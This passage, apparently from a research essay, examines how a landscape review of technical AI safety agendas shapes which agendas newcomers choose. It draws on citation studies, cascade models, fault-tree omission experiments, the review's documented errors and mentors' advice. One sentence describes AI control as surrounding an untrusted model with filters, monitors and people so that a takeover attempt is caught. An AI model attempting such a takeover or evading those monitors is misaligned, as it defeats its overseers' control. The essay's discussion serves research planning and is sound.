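effect of omission = (D₂ − D₁) − (K₂ − K₁)

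D₁ and D₂ are the numbers of newcomers who joined the dropped agendas before and after the editors dropped them, and K₁ and K₂ are the numbers who joined the kept agendas in the same periods. Suppose the dropped agendas went from 20 newcomers to 14 while the kept agendas went from 20 to 22. The estimate would be −8, meaning that eight fewer newcomers joined the dropped agendas than expected. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

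That assumption fails if the editors dropped an agenda because it was already in decline. The 2024 edition set aside agendas with no public output that year, and those would probably have attracted fewer people anyway. Accidental omissions are the useful cases. Steven Byrnes's agenda was one, and the editors restored it to the 2024 edition after he commented. Readers commenting on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* also mentioned work that the editors may have missed, such as the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative.

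Byrnes's case would be too small on its own. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts one FTE on the agenda, so a single new collaborator would double it. If the editors restored the entry quickly, few newcomers would have chosen a direction in the meantime. Readers could also find the work through the older edition or Byrnes's own posts. Daily visits to those posts might show whether the entry brought in readers, but not whether any of them took up the work. A study would need to combine many such omissions. It should probably stop at the 2024 edition, because the 2025 regrouping makes it hard to tell a dropped agenda from one the editors merged into another.

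MATS could get a clearer answer by sending the review to a random half of its applicants a few weeks before they choose streams, then comparing the choices of the two halves. About 800 people reached that stage in Summer 2026, according to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, so each group would have about 400. If 30% of applicants would normally choose a certain kind of stream, a study of this size could reliably detect a change of about nine percentage points. If only 3% would normally choose an agenda, that share would have to roughly double for the study to detect it reliably. Applicants in the other half might read the review anyway, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

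The same experiment could also test for herding. Half of the people given the review could get a version without headcounts. If those who saw the headcounts chose larger agendas more often, they would be responding to how many others had joined. They could still have a sensible reason, such as a better chance of finding a supervisor, so the researchers would also need to ask them why.

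## What has research on other sciences found about reviews and crowding?

Two sociologists have measured what happens to papers after a review article cites them, using several million papers from fields other than AI safety. Nobody has measured a listing effect in AI safety itself. Economists and philosophers have also modelled how people choose between lines of research, and their models help explain when crowding is a problem.

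### Most papers lose citations after a review

McMahan and McFarland (2021), in *Creative Destruction*, asked whether review articles promote the papers they cite or take citations away from them. They studied about 5.9 million articles published in 1,155 journals between 1990 and 2016. They counted any article in an Annual Reviews journal as a review. These journals invite experts to survey a subfield, so their articles have unusual authority. Reviews had cited about 9% of the papers studied.

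Citations to a typical paper peak about five years after publication and then fall, whether or not a review cites it, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. McMahan and McFarland instead modelled how many citations a paper would get each year, given its age, journal, subject, length and reference list. They also estimated how often a review could plausibly have cited the paper but didn't. Then they looked for a break in the citation pattern after a review cited the paper, excluding citations from reviews themselves.

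An average paper received about 11% fewer citations in every year after the first review. That estimate comes from all papers, including the large majority that no review ever cited. Among papers that reviews cited, the median loss was nearly 40%. About 30% of these papers gained citations, and roughly one in eight of those more than doubled their citations.

The most likely reason for the losses is that later authors cite the review instead of the papers in it, so a drop in citations doesn't show that people have abandoned the work. Suppose a student finds an agenda through a review, joins it, and cites only the review in their first paper. The agenda has gained a researcher even though its papers gained no citations from the student's paper. So we can't tell from the 40% figure whether listing an agenda attracts newcomers or puts them off.

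### How reviews rearrange a subfield

McMahan and McFarland also mapped the papers in each review's reference list, linking two papers whenever another article cited both. They compared the map for the seven years before the review with the one for the seven years after. Before the review, a typical subfield had several tight clusters with few links between them. Afterwards, the clusters were looser, and more of the links ran through a few central papers.

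Young subfields might change like this without a review. To allow for that, McMahan and McFarland matched about 6,500 Annual Reviews articles with articles published elsewhere whose reference lists had similar maps. The subfields covered by Annual Reviews still changed more, but not by much. The average distance between papers on the map shrank by an extra 11% of a standard deviation, and clustering fell by an extra 7%. The extra fall in clustering had been 21% in the comparison with a broad sample of ordinary articles, so much of the loosening would probably have happened without a review.

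Most of the papers that moved to the centre already connected separate clusters. For example, papers on purely physical climate modelling formed a dense cluster before a 1997 review of climate models that include economics and politics. Afterwards that cluster thinned out, and authors cited its papers more often alongside the new central works than alongside each other. A paper's existing citation count gave it no extra advantage. Even well-placed connecting papers gained only a little over 10% of a standard deviation in centrality.

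When McMahan and McFarland removed every later article that cited the review, the results hardly changed. They take this to mean that reviews influence a subfield well beyond the articles that cite them. But the same result could appear if the subfield was already reorganising and the journal's editors had noticed early. Matching reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because editors may know things about a subfield that don't show up in its citations.

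The shallow review probably has a weaker effect of this kind. In an Annual Reviews article, an expert explains how separate bodies of work fit together and which papers matter most. The shallow review is a list by non-specialists that mostly doesn't rank the work it includes. Many of the matched articles were also reviews, so the extra changes seem to depend on the standing of Annual Reviews, which the shallow review doesn't have.

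Its choice of categories could still matter. When Arb Research regrouped the field by type of solution in 2025, readers saw different work grouped together. In a blog post about the study, McMahan points out that different review authors would make different papers central, and that reviews could reinforce existing barriers in science, such as those based on gender or race. A list's editors also decide what to include, so they could have a similar influence even without ranking anything.

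### Large fields and entrenched papers

The number of papers in a field may also affect which ones get attention. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014. They divided the papers into 241 subjects and compared years when a subject had few papers with years when it had many.

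| Papers published in the subject that year | 1,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Share of new papers that disrupt earlier work | 49% | 13% |
| Median time for a successful paper to reach the top 0.1% by citations | 9 years | Under a year |

A correlation of 1 would mean the ranking stayed the same. A paper counts as disruptive if later authors tend to cite it without citing the work it built on. In the largest fields, yearly citations held steady for the most-cited papers but fell by about 17% a year for papers just outside the top 1%.

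Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Readers with too many papers to read judge a new one by how it relates to famous work, which encourages authors to stay close to that work. New ideas also arrive so quickly that none holds people's attention long enough to spread gradually.

The data fit this explanation but don't establish it. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans consider the possibility that a new field explores until it finds a productive set of core works, and then grows because of them. They couldn't rule this out, although they found that size mattered even after they accounted for the passage of time. Entrenched papers also don't prove that a field is stuck. The most-cited paper in molecular biology, a 1976 description of a way to measure protein, had held first place every year since 1982, while the field made enormous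 progress.

AI safety is still close to the small end of this range, according to Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers. Chu and Evans found that the top papers in fields of that size changed a lot from year to year. But AI safety is growing fast and may not stay small for long. Many safety researchers also publish at general machine-learning conferences, where reviewers have far more papers to deal with. If entrenchment depends on the size of that wider field, it could already be a problem.

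### When following others is rational

Citation patterns don't show why people end up on the same work. Each of them may be making a sensible decision. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes people who choose one after another, each able to see what earlier people chose but not why.

Suppose newcomers are choosing between agendas A and B, and at the start each is equally likely to be better. Each newcomer reads for a month and forms an impression that is right 75% of the time.

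1. The first newcomer follows their own impression.
2. The second can work out what the first one thought. If their impressions agree, they make the same choice. If not, the evidence is evenly balanced and they toss a coin.
3. Suppose the first two both chose A, but the third newcomer's impression favours B. That impression only cancels out the first person's. The second person's choice is still some evidence for A, because someone who favoured B would have chosen A only half the time. The chance that A is better is therefore 58%, and the third newcomer joins A against their own impression.
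4. The fourth newcomer knows that the third would have joined A whatever they thought, so the third choice tells them nothing. They are in the same position as the third newcomer and also join A, as does everyone after them.

Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade. A hundred people could be working on A because of the impressions of the first two. With these numbers, the cascade settles on the worse agenda about 19% of the time. A newcomer who relied only on their own reading would be wrong 25% of the time, so following the others is rational. But the group never benefits from what the later arrivals learned. If the first nine newcomers had shared their impressions and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong only about 5% of the time.

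In this model, a cascade can form when newcomers know only how many more people chose one option than the other, without the full history of who chose what. The shallow review's FTE estimates give readers a rough version of that information.

Because a cascade rests on little evidence, a small amount of new public information can break it. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that when people's impressions are right 75% of the time, an average of ten public releases of information per 1,000 people raises the chance of ending up with the better option from 81% to 98%. Each release was no more reliable than one person's impression. By this reasoning, a well-argued critique in a review entry could help a lot, even if it was only as reliable as one newcomer's month of reading.

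The paper's real examples are only suggestive. For decades, surgeons routinely removed children's tonsils without good evidence that it helped. In England in 1938, the operation was half as common as the national average in some regions and three times as common in others. A cascade could explain this, but so could differences in how doctors trained. Bikhchandani and colleagues also predict that whether a scientific theory catches on should depend partly on the reputation of its first supporters, but they offer no data on this.

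AI safety researchers also publish their reasons, which makes a lasting cascade less likely. In the model, if people can see each other's impressions, enough contrary evidence changes what they do. A newcomer who learns why 40 people joined an agenda can therefore judge the agenda much better than one who knows only that they joined.

### Nine newcomers and two agendas

In research, each extra person on an agenda usually adds less, so it is often wrong to assume, as the cascade model does, that an agenda is equally worth joining however many people are already on it. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, starts with chemistry in the 1770s, when almost every chemist in Europe accepted that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston. By 1804 chemists had abandoned the theory. If they had all judged the evidence in the same way, they would have changed sides together,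 leaving nobody to work on the less likely theory in case it was right. A community may therefore do better when some members work on what they consider the second-best option.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Nine newcomers choose between agendas A and B. If *n* people join an agenda, its chance of success is:

- A: 0.6 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)
- B: 0.3 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)

A has a 30% chance of success with one person working on it, 45% with two, and never more than 60%. B's chance is half of A's for the same number of people. The expected number of successes is the sum of the two chances. If all nine people work on A, that is about 0.60. The best split is five on A and four on B, which gives 0.58 + 0.28, or about 0.86. The four people on B add 0.28 there, whereas they would have added less than 0.02 by joining the other five on A.

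Whether the newcomers reach that split depends on what they know and what they want:

| How the nine choose | On A | On B | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each joins the agenda more likely to succeed | 9 | 0 | 0.60 |
| One at a time, seeing current headcounts, each joins where they add most | 5 | 4 | 0.86 |
| One at a time, seeing current headcounts, each joins where their equal share of the credit would be largest | 6 | 3 | 0.85 |
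| All at once, seeing headcounts of zero, each joins where they would add most | 9 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Each tosses a coin | Varies | Varies | 0.83 on average |

Current headcounts help newcomers a lot if they want to know how much they would add to each agenda. The first person adds 0.30 to the chance of success by joining A, compared with 0.15 by joining B. Once A has two people and B has none, the next person adds more by joining B. Headcounts don't help someone who just wants to be on the agenda more likely to succeed, because A has a 30% chance with only one person, and B can never reach that.

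They can also fail when everyone reads the same outdated figures. If both agendas start empty and all nine newcomers choose in the same week, each correctly calculates that the first person on A adds more than the first person on B, and all nine join A. They would do much better if each chose by tossing a coin. The shallow review has a similar weakness, because everyone who reads an edition during the year sees the same headcounts, however many readers have already acted on them.

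Wanting credit spreads people across agendas nearly as well as wanting to help does. Each person gets a smaller share of the credit in a crowded agenda, so some people choose B for selfish reasons. Kitcher reached a similar conclusion. *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013), a set of lecture slides, summarises his view as saying that scientists who seek fame may make science more successful than those who only seek the truth. In 2003 the philosopher Michael Strevens made a related argument about the priority rule, which gives credit to the first person to make a discovery. The rule gives people a reason to avoid a race that already has many strong competitors.

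Both philosophers' models assume that scientists know how many people are on each project and how likely it is to succeed. On the project page *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Michael Weisberg describes work with Ryan Muldoon that slightly relaxed two of the main assumptions. The models then behaved very differently, and Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that the models can't support the claim that the priority rule produces the best division of labour. AI safety newcomers are far from meeting those assumptions, since headcounts are rough guesses and nobody can say whether an agenda's chance of success is 60% or 6%.

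The nine-newcomer example also depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of adding people shrinks. There, each person halves the gap between an agenda's current chance of success and its maximum. If each person closed only a tenth of the gap, the best split would be eight and one, and it would barely beat putting all nine on A (0.372 against 0.368). Spreading out would be even less attractive if an agenda needed a team before it could achieve anything. So a high headcount alone is not a good reason to avoid an agenda.

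### Keeping several options open for a while

People on different agendas also learn from each other's results, and this can lead a whole field to drop a good idea too soon. Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, modelled scientists choosing between an established method that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time. The scientists don't know that the new method is better. In each round they use the method they currently prefer, then update their beliefs based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. If a run of bad luck makes everyone give up on the new method, nobody collects any more data on it, so they never discover their mistake.

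Limiting contact between the scientists made this less likely, because a misleading result reached only a few of them and others kept testing the new method. Starting with very strong opinions had the same benefit. But when Zollman combined the two, the disagreement never ended and the group failed to settle on the better method. A field therefore needs diversity that lasts long enough for scientists to test the options and then fades.

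Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, tested how much the benefit of limited contact depends on the model's settings. They ran this kind of model at least 10,000 times for each setting. With ten scientists who each made 1,000 trials per round, limited contact improved the success rate by less than two percentage points when the new method worked 51% of the time, and gave no benefit when it worked 52.5% of the time.

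Larger groups also gained little from limited contact. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original 50.1%, groups in which everyone shared results chose correctly in 99.12% of runs, after an average of 20 rounds. Groups in which each scientist heard from only two others always chose correctly, but took an average of 1,977 rounds. Limited contact helped noticeably only when there were few scientists, little data per round and two methods that were hard to tell apart.

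The usual historical example is also doubtful. The medical literature from the decade before Eddy Palmer's influential 1954 study suggests that researchers had already abandoned the correct theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which they supposedly gave up because of that study.

The value of temporary diversity itself is better supported, since Rosenstock and colleagues found that it held in all the models they discussed. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* applies the idea to teams in general and argues that many of the known ways to improve a team's solutions work by keeping different ideas under consideration for longer.

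AI safety has some of the features that make learning difficult in these models. Many agendas have only a few people working on them, and it is hard to tell which agendas are more promising. But every trial in Zollman's model has a clear result, while someone working on how to control a future superintelligence may wait years for any sign of whether their approach works. A newcomer therefore can't use these models to work out how long to stay with an unpopular agenda.

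They also don't give newcomers a good reason to avoid landscape reviews. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that a community can protect itself without hiding information, as long as some of its members keep working on the option that looks less promising. Training programmes can help by keeping places open for agendas that look less promising. MATS does something similar by choosing new mentors partly for their topics, although its staff boost agendas they find interesting, which may not be the ones most researchers have given up on.

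## What do the reviews leave out, and why do readers miss it?

A newcomer can't choose an agenda they have never heard of, so what a review leaves out can affect their choice. The shallow review's editors state their main exclusions, and readers have found smaller gaps and some errors. Experiments from the 1970s with a diagram of car trouble help explain why people overlook what is missing from a list, even when warned that it is incomplete.

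### What the editors leave out on purpose

Arb Research defines AI safety as technical work to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended harmful effects. The definition includes capability restraint, which roughly means limiting what AI systems can do, but the 2025 edition leaves out most of that work. It also excludes policy, strategy, misuse, AI rights and indirect risks, along with technical work close to policy or products, such as standards and highly secure data centres. It doesn't cover security or resilience.

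Some of these areas have places for newcomers. MATS had six governance mentors in Winter 2024–25 and a stream on defensive cybersecurity in Summer 2026. Someone who read only the shallow review would have had no reason to consider either.

In 2023, Leech left out governance and advocacy, reasoning that such work gets attention anyway. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* omits them again but acknowledges that the omission had become more serious. By then the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long known for theoretical alignment research, had turned to policy. 80,000 Hours had also made governance researcher its top recommended career, a position technical safety had held for four years.

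The exclusions also affect the counts inside the review. One of the 13 "orthodox problems" is that people may be unable to check the complex plans needed to prevent a catastrophe. The 2025 edition lists no agendas for this problem because, according to the 2024 edition, it is largely outside the review's scope. Three others are also largely out of scope: dangerous capabilities, competitors deploying an unsafe system first, and preventing catastrophe fairly. Together the four problems account for only 8 of the 128 matches between problems and agendas in 2025.

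One commenter on the 2024 edition was working on two of these problems by developing ways for people to coordinate better, but didn't really consider the work technical AI safety. A newcomer who took the low counts as a sign of neglect would overlook people like this commenter.

### What the editors can't find

The editors use only public information, mostly papers and blog posts, so they miss private documents and much of what researchers say to each other in chat groups. The entries on OpenAI in the 2024 edition show the effect. One team's entry begins with "No detail" and adds only that the team apparently has some kind of oversight role across the company. For another team, the editors couldn't tell whether its method changes the model during training or acts while the model is producing an answer.

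The reviews can also miss early work, because researchers may talk about an idea long before they can write a paper on it. A commenter on the 2023 edition, apparently Leech, called new work by the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio a big omission, but added that Bengio's talk hadn't been very precise. Two years later, the review had an entry on Scientist AI, Bengio's proposal for powerful models that help with science without acting as agents. Newcomers who relied on the review would have missed the idea when few people were working on it.

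Reviews can also miss academic work because it is hard to find. The 2024 edition warns that its list is "not exhaustive", particularly for academic research, and its authors found it difficult to track people who don't post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. For 2025 the team searched preprints for a few terms such as "AI safety". They could miss a paper that describes the same problem in other words, unless they found it through its author or someone else's list of links. One 2023 commenter thought that most of the alignment work that will eventually matter is being done under other labels, such as control theory.

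The team collected more than 2,000 papers, organisations and posts for 2025 and kept about 700. It also reports 3,300 candidate links without explaining how the two totals relate, so it kept somewhere between 21% and 35%. These percentages don't measure how much relevant work is missing, because some of the rejected papers used "alignment" in a sense unrelated to AI safety, and neither total includes work the team never found.

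Arb Research reports that its language models systematically missed things when filtering and sorting the links. The editors checked only the links that passed the models' cautious first filter, so they would have missed any relevant paper the models discarded unless they found it another way. They have published all the candidate links, so readers can check for themselves. They also warn that leaving out a paper or researcher is "not strong negative evidence about their relevance".

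### Gaps and errors that readers found

In 2023, one commenter thought the list was missing an agenda that aimed to surround an untrusted model with filters, other models and people, so that a takeover attempt would be less likely to succeed and more likely to be caught. Researchers now call this AI control, and the 2025 edition lists 22 outputs for it. The 2023 list also has an entry on control evaluations, which Leech may have added in response. Another commenter named self-other overlap, which trains models to represent themselves and others in similar ways to make the models more honest.

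Not every comment of this kind shows a mistake. People often write in about their own work, and the editors have to decide whether it belongs. One reader of the 2024 edition suggested a new category, possibly called "Understand ourselves", to fit an article on AI and social reform. Some gaps also go unreported, since an academic who has never heard of the review won't complain about being left out.

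Errors are harder to dispute than omissions. Leech warned in 2023 that the first edition probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims, and readers of all three editions have found some:

| Edition | Problem | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A $68,000 grant appeared beside a project whose researcher had received nothing | The funder later told the researcher that a grant was coming after all |
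| 2023 and 2024 | A summary of a plan appeared as a critique of it | A reader objected both times; the 2024 thread shows no reply |
| 2024 | The entry on Alex Altair's group had an old name and a doubtful headcount | The authors replied that they had made the changes |
| 2024 | The spreadsheet had two entries for the Center for AI Safety, one under its initials | The thread shows no reply |
| 2024 | The same list of reviews appeared twice | The authors corrected it |
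| 2025 | The entry on AE Studio had invented titles | The thread shows no reply, but the review's website has a real title |

The mistaken critique shows how an error can survive from one edition to the next. Nate Soares had written a comment summarising a plan for safe AI, and said explicitly that he was trying to "regurgitate the idea". Leech listed the comment as a critique of the plan. A reader pointed this out in 2023, but the 2024 edition listed it as a critique again, under the related agenda of guaranteed-safe AI, and the reader posted the same correction again. The 2024 edition had started from the previous year's list, which saves a lot of work but carries old mistakes forward.

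In another case, the authors and a reader disagreed about what counts as a critique. The reader wanted them to remove Adam Gleave's criticism of guaranteed-safe AI because it gave no reasons. The authors kept it but added a footnote with the reader's objection. This seems fair, since a newcomer can now see that an expert was unconvinced and didn't explain why.

The 2025 entry on AE Studio, a company that looks for neglected alignment ideas and builds prototypes of them, had more serious errors. A commenter from the company reported that none of the three listed outputs, including "Learning Representations of Alignment", existed under the titles given. The links led to real work with other titles. The listed critique, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", didn't seem to exist, and its link was a placeholder containing the word "example".

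The commenter suspected that a language model had made up the titles, and didn't know how many other entries had the same problem. Arb Research says it gave models only one simple task at a time, such as extracting details from papers or formatting, and watched the results closely. When another reader asked how much AI had helped with the writing, the team answered that people had written all of it. A model could still have made up the titles while extracting details or formatting.

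By February 2026, the agenda's page on the review's website, *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, listed a real paper the commenter had named, which suggests the team corrected the entry. The paper is on self-other overlap, the topic a reader had reported missing in 2023.

The invented critique could have misled a newcomer more than the invented titles, because the titles still linked to real work, while anyone who only counted the critiques would have thought that at least one person had argued against the agenda. A reader could find any other entry where all the titles are wrong by opening one link in each of the roughly 70 entries.

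### Why an incomplete list can look complete

The reader who thought the 2024 edition left out almost nothing was relying on an "intuition-check", which is a poor way to find gaps in a list. The edition itself stated near the top that its list wasn't exhaustive. This reader had already used a map of AI governance, so they may have been thinking only of technical work.

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people judge a fault tree, a diagram that sorts possible problems into branches with specific causes under each. Theirs showed why a car might not start, with branches such as battery problems and fuel problems. One group of students saw a tree with six named branches and a seventh for all other problems. Two other groups saw trees without three of the named branches. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

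The instructions warned all of them that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the average answers:

| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | Short tree A (29 students) | Short tree B (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | Removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | Removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | Removed |
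| Ignition system | 14.4% | Removed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | Removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | Removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| "All other problems" if students had fully allowed for the removed branches | | 46.8% | 61.1% |

Students who saw the full tree attributed 39% of failures to the three branches missing from tree A. If the students with tree A had noticed what was missing, they would have added that 39% to "all other problems". They added only about 6% and attributed nearly all the rest to the branches they could still see. Students with tree B added about 15%, though the branches missing from their tree accounted for 53%.

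The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The 16 mechanics with tree A put 21.5% under "all other problems". They would have needed to put 44.1% there to match the answers of the 13 who saw the full tree. Slovic and colleagues call the experts almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics allowed for about 41% of what was missing, compared with 16% for the students with the same tree. The groups were small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about a subject adjusted better, though still not fully.

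Newcomers may notice fewer of the gaps in landscape reviews than experienced researchers do. Experts who check a draft may therefore think its limits are obvious when a beginner would miss them.

### What causes the effect, and does it apply to reviews?

The usual explanation is availability, which means that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. A diagram makes the causes it lists easy to think of. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this alongside two other explanations:

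- **Credibility.** People may reasonably trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes.
- **Ambiguity.** Some causes fit under more than one branch. Someone who thinks of a loose cable might put it under "battery" if the tree has no branch for the starting system.

The study varied the credibility of the story that came with the tree, and looked separately at how people came up with causes and how they sorted them. Availability was a broad problem and ambiguity made it worse, but credibility explained none of the effect.

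Both availability and ambiguity could matter for a landscape review. Its categories overlap a lot, so a reader who thinks of a missing topic may assume it falls under a listed one. Credibility might matter more than it did for the car diagram, since readers know the editors spent months on the list and asked experts to check it.

A weakness of the original experiment is that its "correct" figure of 46.8% comes from other students' answers, not from records of real breakdowns. People tend to give a cause more weight when it is named, so the students who saw the full tree may have overestimated some of its branches. The results show that people's answers depend on what the diagram includes, but not which group was closer to the truth.

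Nobody seems to have tried the experiment with a landscape review, and newcomers differ from the students in it. The students knew that cars have ignition systems but didn't think of them, whereas a newcomer may never have heard of a missing agenda. That could make the effect stronger. But newcomers can read other documents and ask people, while the students had only the diagram. The size of the gap matters too. Leaving out all of governance is a bit like removing a main branch of the diagram, but leaving out one researcher's agenda is more like removing a single faulty valve.

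Readers can also get the wrong sense of proportion from a list that includes something from every area. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which two American newspapers printed about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. In a separate study, people thought homicide was about as common as death from stroke, but stroke killed about 11 times as many people.

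After controlling for the true number of deaths, the researchers found correlations of 0.89 and 0.85 between people's estimates and the deaths reported in each newspaper. Slovic and colleagues point out that newspapers may print what people already care about, so the influence could run in either direction. The shallow review is similarly unbalanced, because its editors mostly capture work that someone can already write a paper on. A reader could easily take the number of links under an agenda as a measure of how much thought has gone into it.

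### Does a long list suggest progress?

The 2024 edition disagrees with a commenter who opposed the review because its length would suggest a lot of progress. But it mentions the objection near the top, calls what follows "an exercise in quantity", and tells readers to consider whether all this activity actually helps.

The research on fault trees gives the objection some support. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree thought the car was less likely overall to fail to start. Listing more ways for something to happen apparently makes it seem more likely. If that also applies to ways of making AI safe, someone who sees 70 agendas will be more hopeful than someone who sees the same research under ten headings. A reader who compares the 200 links of 2023 with the 800 of 2025 could also mistake a more thorough search for faster progress.

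The authors' warning may not be enough to prevent this. The students in the car experiment were also warned, and they still missed most of what had been left out. They might have done even worse without the warning, but the experiment had no unwarned group for comparison. Abandoning the review wouldn't solve the problem either, because newcomers would then depend even more on whichever agendas they happened to hear of.

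### Would another format help?

One reader of the 2023 edition proposed a community wiki where researchers could describe their own work in terms they endorse and everyone could help keep it current. The reader recognised that someone would have to keep out illegitimate entries, and that people may not agree on what counts as legitimate. They suggested a simpler version, in which researchers post descriptions as comments and readers vote on them. But votes would tend to favour agendas that are already popular, and newcomers would see those first. Another commenter warned that a list people care about also comes under pressure from those who want to look good on it.

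A reader of the 2024 edition preferred a public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share files and propose changes to them. Researchers could correct their entries or add missing ones, and the site would record every change. The team published its data and code on GitHub with the 2025 edition, so outsiders can now inspect them. A dated record of changes would have been especially useful for the AE Studio entry, because readers have to work out from the website whether anyone corrected it. A repository helps less with omissions, because somebody still has to notice that an agenda is missing.

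Having researchers write their own entries would fix some of the inaccuracies. AE Studio's staff, for example, would not have invented titles for the company's own papers. Researchers don't always exaggerate, either. In two of the corrections described earlier, they reported fewer people than the review allowed for. The bigger problem is that few researchers will write the best case against their own agenda.

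The 2024 edition partly solves this problem by including researchers' objections to the editors' descriptions in its footnotes. In one, the theorist Vanessa Kosoy calls a view in the review "very myopic". Kosoy doesn't expect plain foundation models (large general-purpose models) to transform the world, and thinks that if they did, it would be because they were implicitly doing reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). Newcomers can learn a lot from a disagreement like this, and it takes little extra space.

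The most ambitious proposal came from a commenter who asked in 2023 for an openly opinionated survey of the whole field. The commenter accepted that its author would need to understand all the agendas deeply, and that some would get much more attention than others. Another commenter had spent roughly 100 hours on each opinionated assessment. At that rate, covering 70 agendas would take 7,000 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work, and the first entries would be out of date before the last were finished. Surveys of a single area, such as interpretability, would be more realistic.

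The shallow review may have discouraged at least one person from writing an opinionated survey. A commenter strongly agreed that such a survey would be valuable and said they would consider writing one if the shallow review didn't already exist. Someone replied that the two serve very different purposes and that one shouldn't prevent the other. That seems right, because a reader who finds an agenda in an index still needs help judging it.

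None of these formats would do much about the areas that the editors exclude on purpose. The editors could easily keep those areas in the list as empty headings, each with a link to a review that covers them. The 2024 edition does this once, for a group that had moved into governance. The authors say the group is out of scope but link to its work.

Some evidence suggests that such specific reminders change people's judgements. In a 2012 experiment, 32 men with experience of planning searches estimated the chance that a missing person had left the search area. Those who first considered five ways this could have happened gave a higher estimate than those who first considered ways the person could still be inside it. A heading for governance, halfway down a list of technical agendas, might similarly remind a newcomer that other options exist. The editors could test this by showing half of a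 group of newcomers a version with the extra headings, then asking the whole group to estimate what share of people working on AI risk the list leaves out.

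## What do reviewers and experienced researchers advise beyond reading the survey?

The shallow review's editors treat it as a starting point and tell readers what to do next. Experienced researchers also advise newcomers on finding a mentor, picking a project and knowing when to drop it. They disagree about how soon newcomers should rely on their own judgement. Almost all of them argue from personal experience, without comparing people who followed their advice with people who didn't.

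### The editors' instructions

Arb Research wants the review to help readers find "who to talk to for actual information". Newcomers can therefore use an entry to work out whom to ask, and should expect to learn the important things from that person.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* leaves readers to judge whether the listed work helps, but it links to one researcher's opinion of the year's best work. The critiques in each entry are the natural place to start judging.

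In 2023, Leech advised most readers to read only the editorial and skim the section they worked in. Leech also suggested copying the list and making a smaller one, which suits newcomers better because they don't have a section yet. This is now easy because the 2025 edition comes with a spreadsheet of agendas and papers. A newcomer could delete every agenda they can't imagine working on, open a few links for each of the rest, and keep cutting until three are left.

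The editors also ask readers to report mistakes and promise to fix them. Someone who reads a whole paper for each agenda on a shortlist will spend far longer on each agenda than the editors did, and may well find mistakes.

Leech's editorial on the year, which outgrew the 2025 review and became a separate essay, is mostly about how capable and how safe AI models had become. It has little advice on choosing an agenda, but Leech does recommend the talks and papers from four conferences for learning about forthcoming work. Leech also complains that outside researchers test safety methods one at a time, although AI companies use several together. Someone looking for a project could consider testing these methods in combination.

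### Should a mentor or a problem come first?

Nanda (2025), in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, advises newcomers to make finding a good mentor a major priority. The main reason is that research taste, the intuition for which ideas will work, develops slowly, since it may take months to find out whether an idea was good. While newcomers are developing it, they can rely on a mentor's judgement by working on a problem the mentor suggests. As a new supervisor, Nanda was surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting could make. A mentor can also press someone to abandon a direction that isn't working.

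Richard Ngo gives similar advice to people with little research experience. He thinks alignment is short of mentors and that most of the best mentors work on other subjects, so a newcomer may do better to learn research outside alignment. Because a doctorate takes years, however, he tells prospective students to make sure their supervisor would be excited about alignment-relevant work.

*Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* gives the opposite advice. Its writer, tsvibt, has spent about a decade on what they consider the hard problem, and tells newcomers to learn from other people's conclusions while continuing to doubt the assumptions behind them. According to tsvibt, the most important problems tend to be illegible, and people who work on them get less funding, fewer jobs and less mentorship. If so, a newcomer who waits for a good mentor will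 usually end up on some other problem, and could publish a paper under an excellent supervisor without ever working on the hard part.

This is close to Wentworth's streetlight argument, but it also suggests that an agenda may have no mentors listed because nobody knows how to begin working on it. Such an agenda could still matter a great deal.

Early exposure to other people's ideas may also have a drawback. *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* advises newcomers to write down naive hypotheses before they know the literature, because other people's framings of a problem are harder to ignore afterwards. A mentor the newcomer admires would probably have a stronger effect than a paper.

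Nanda, who favours mentors, finds that novices often become convinced of a research direction well before they can recognise a bad idea. Nanda thinks following such a conviction once or twice and finding it was wrong is often a good lesson, as long as the project is short. Without feedback, the same mistake could last a year. Ngo is harsher about beginners who want to do purely conceptual research, and tells them to assume it is useless until they have turned it into code or proofs.

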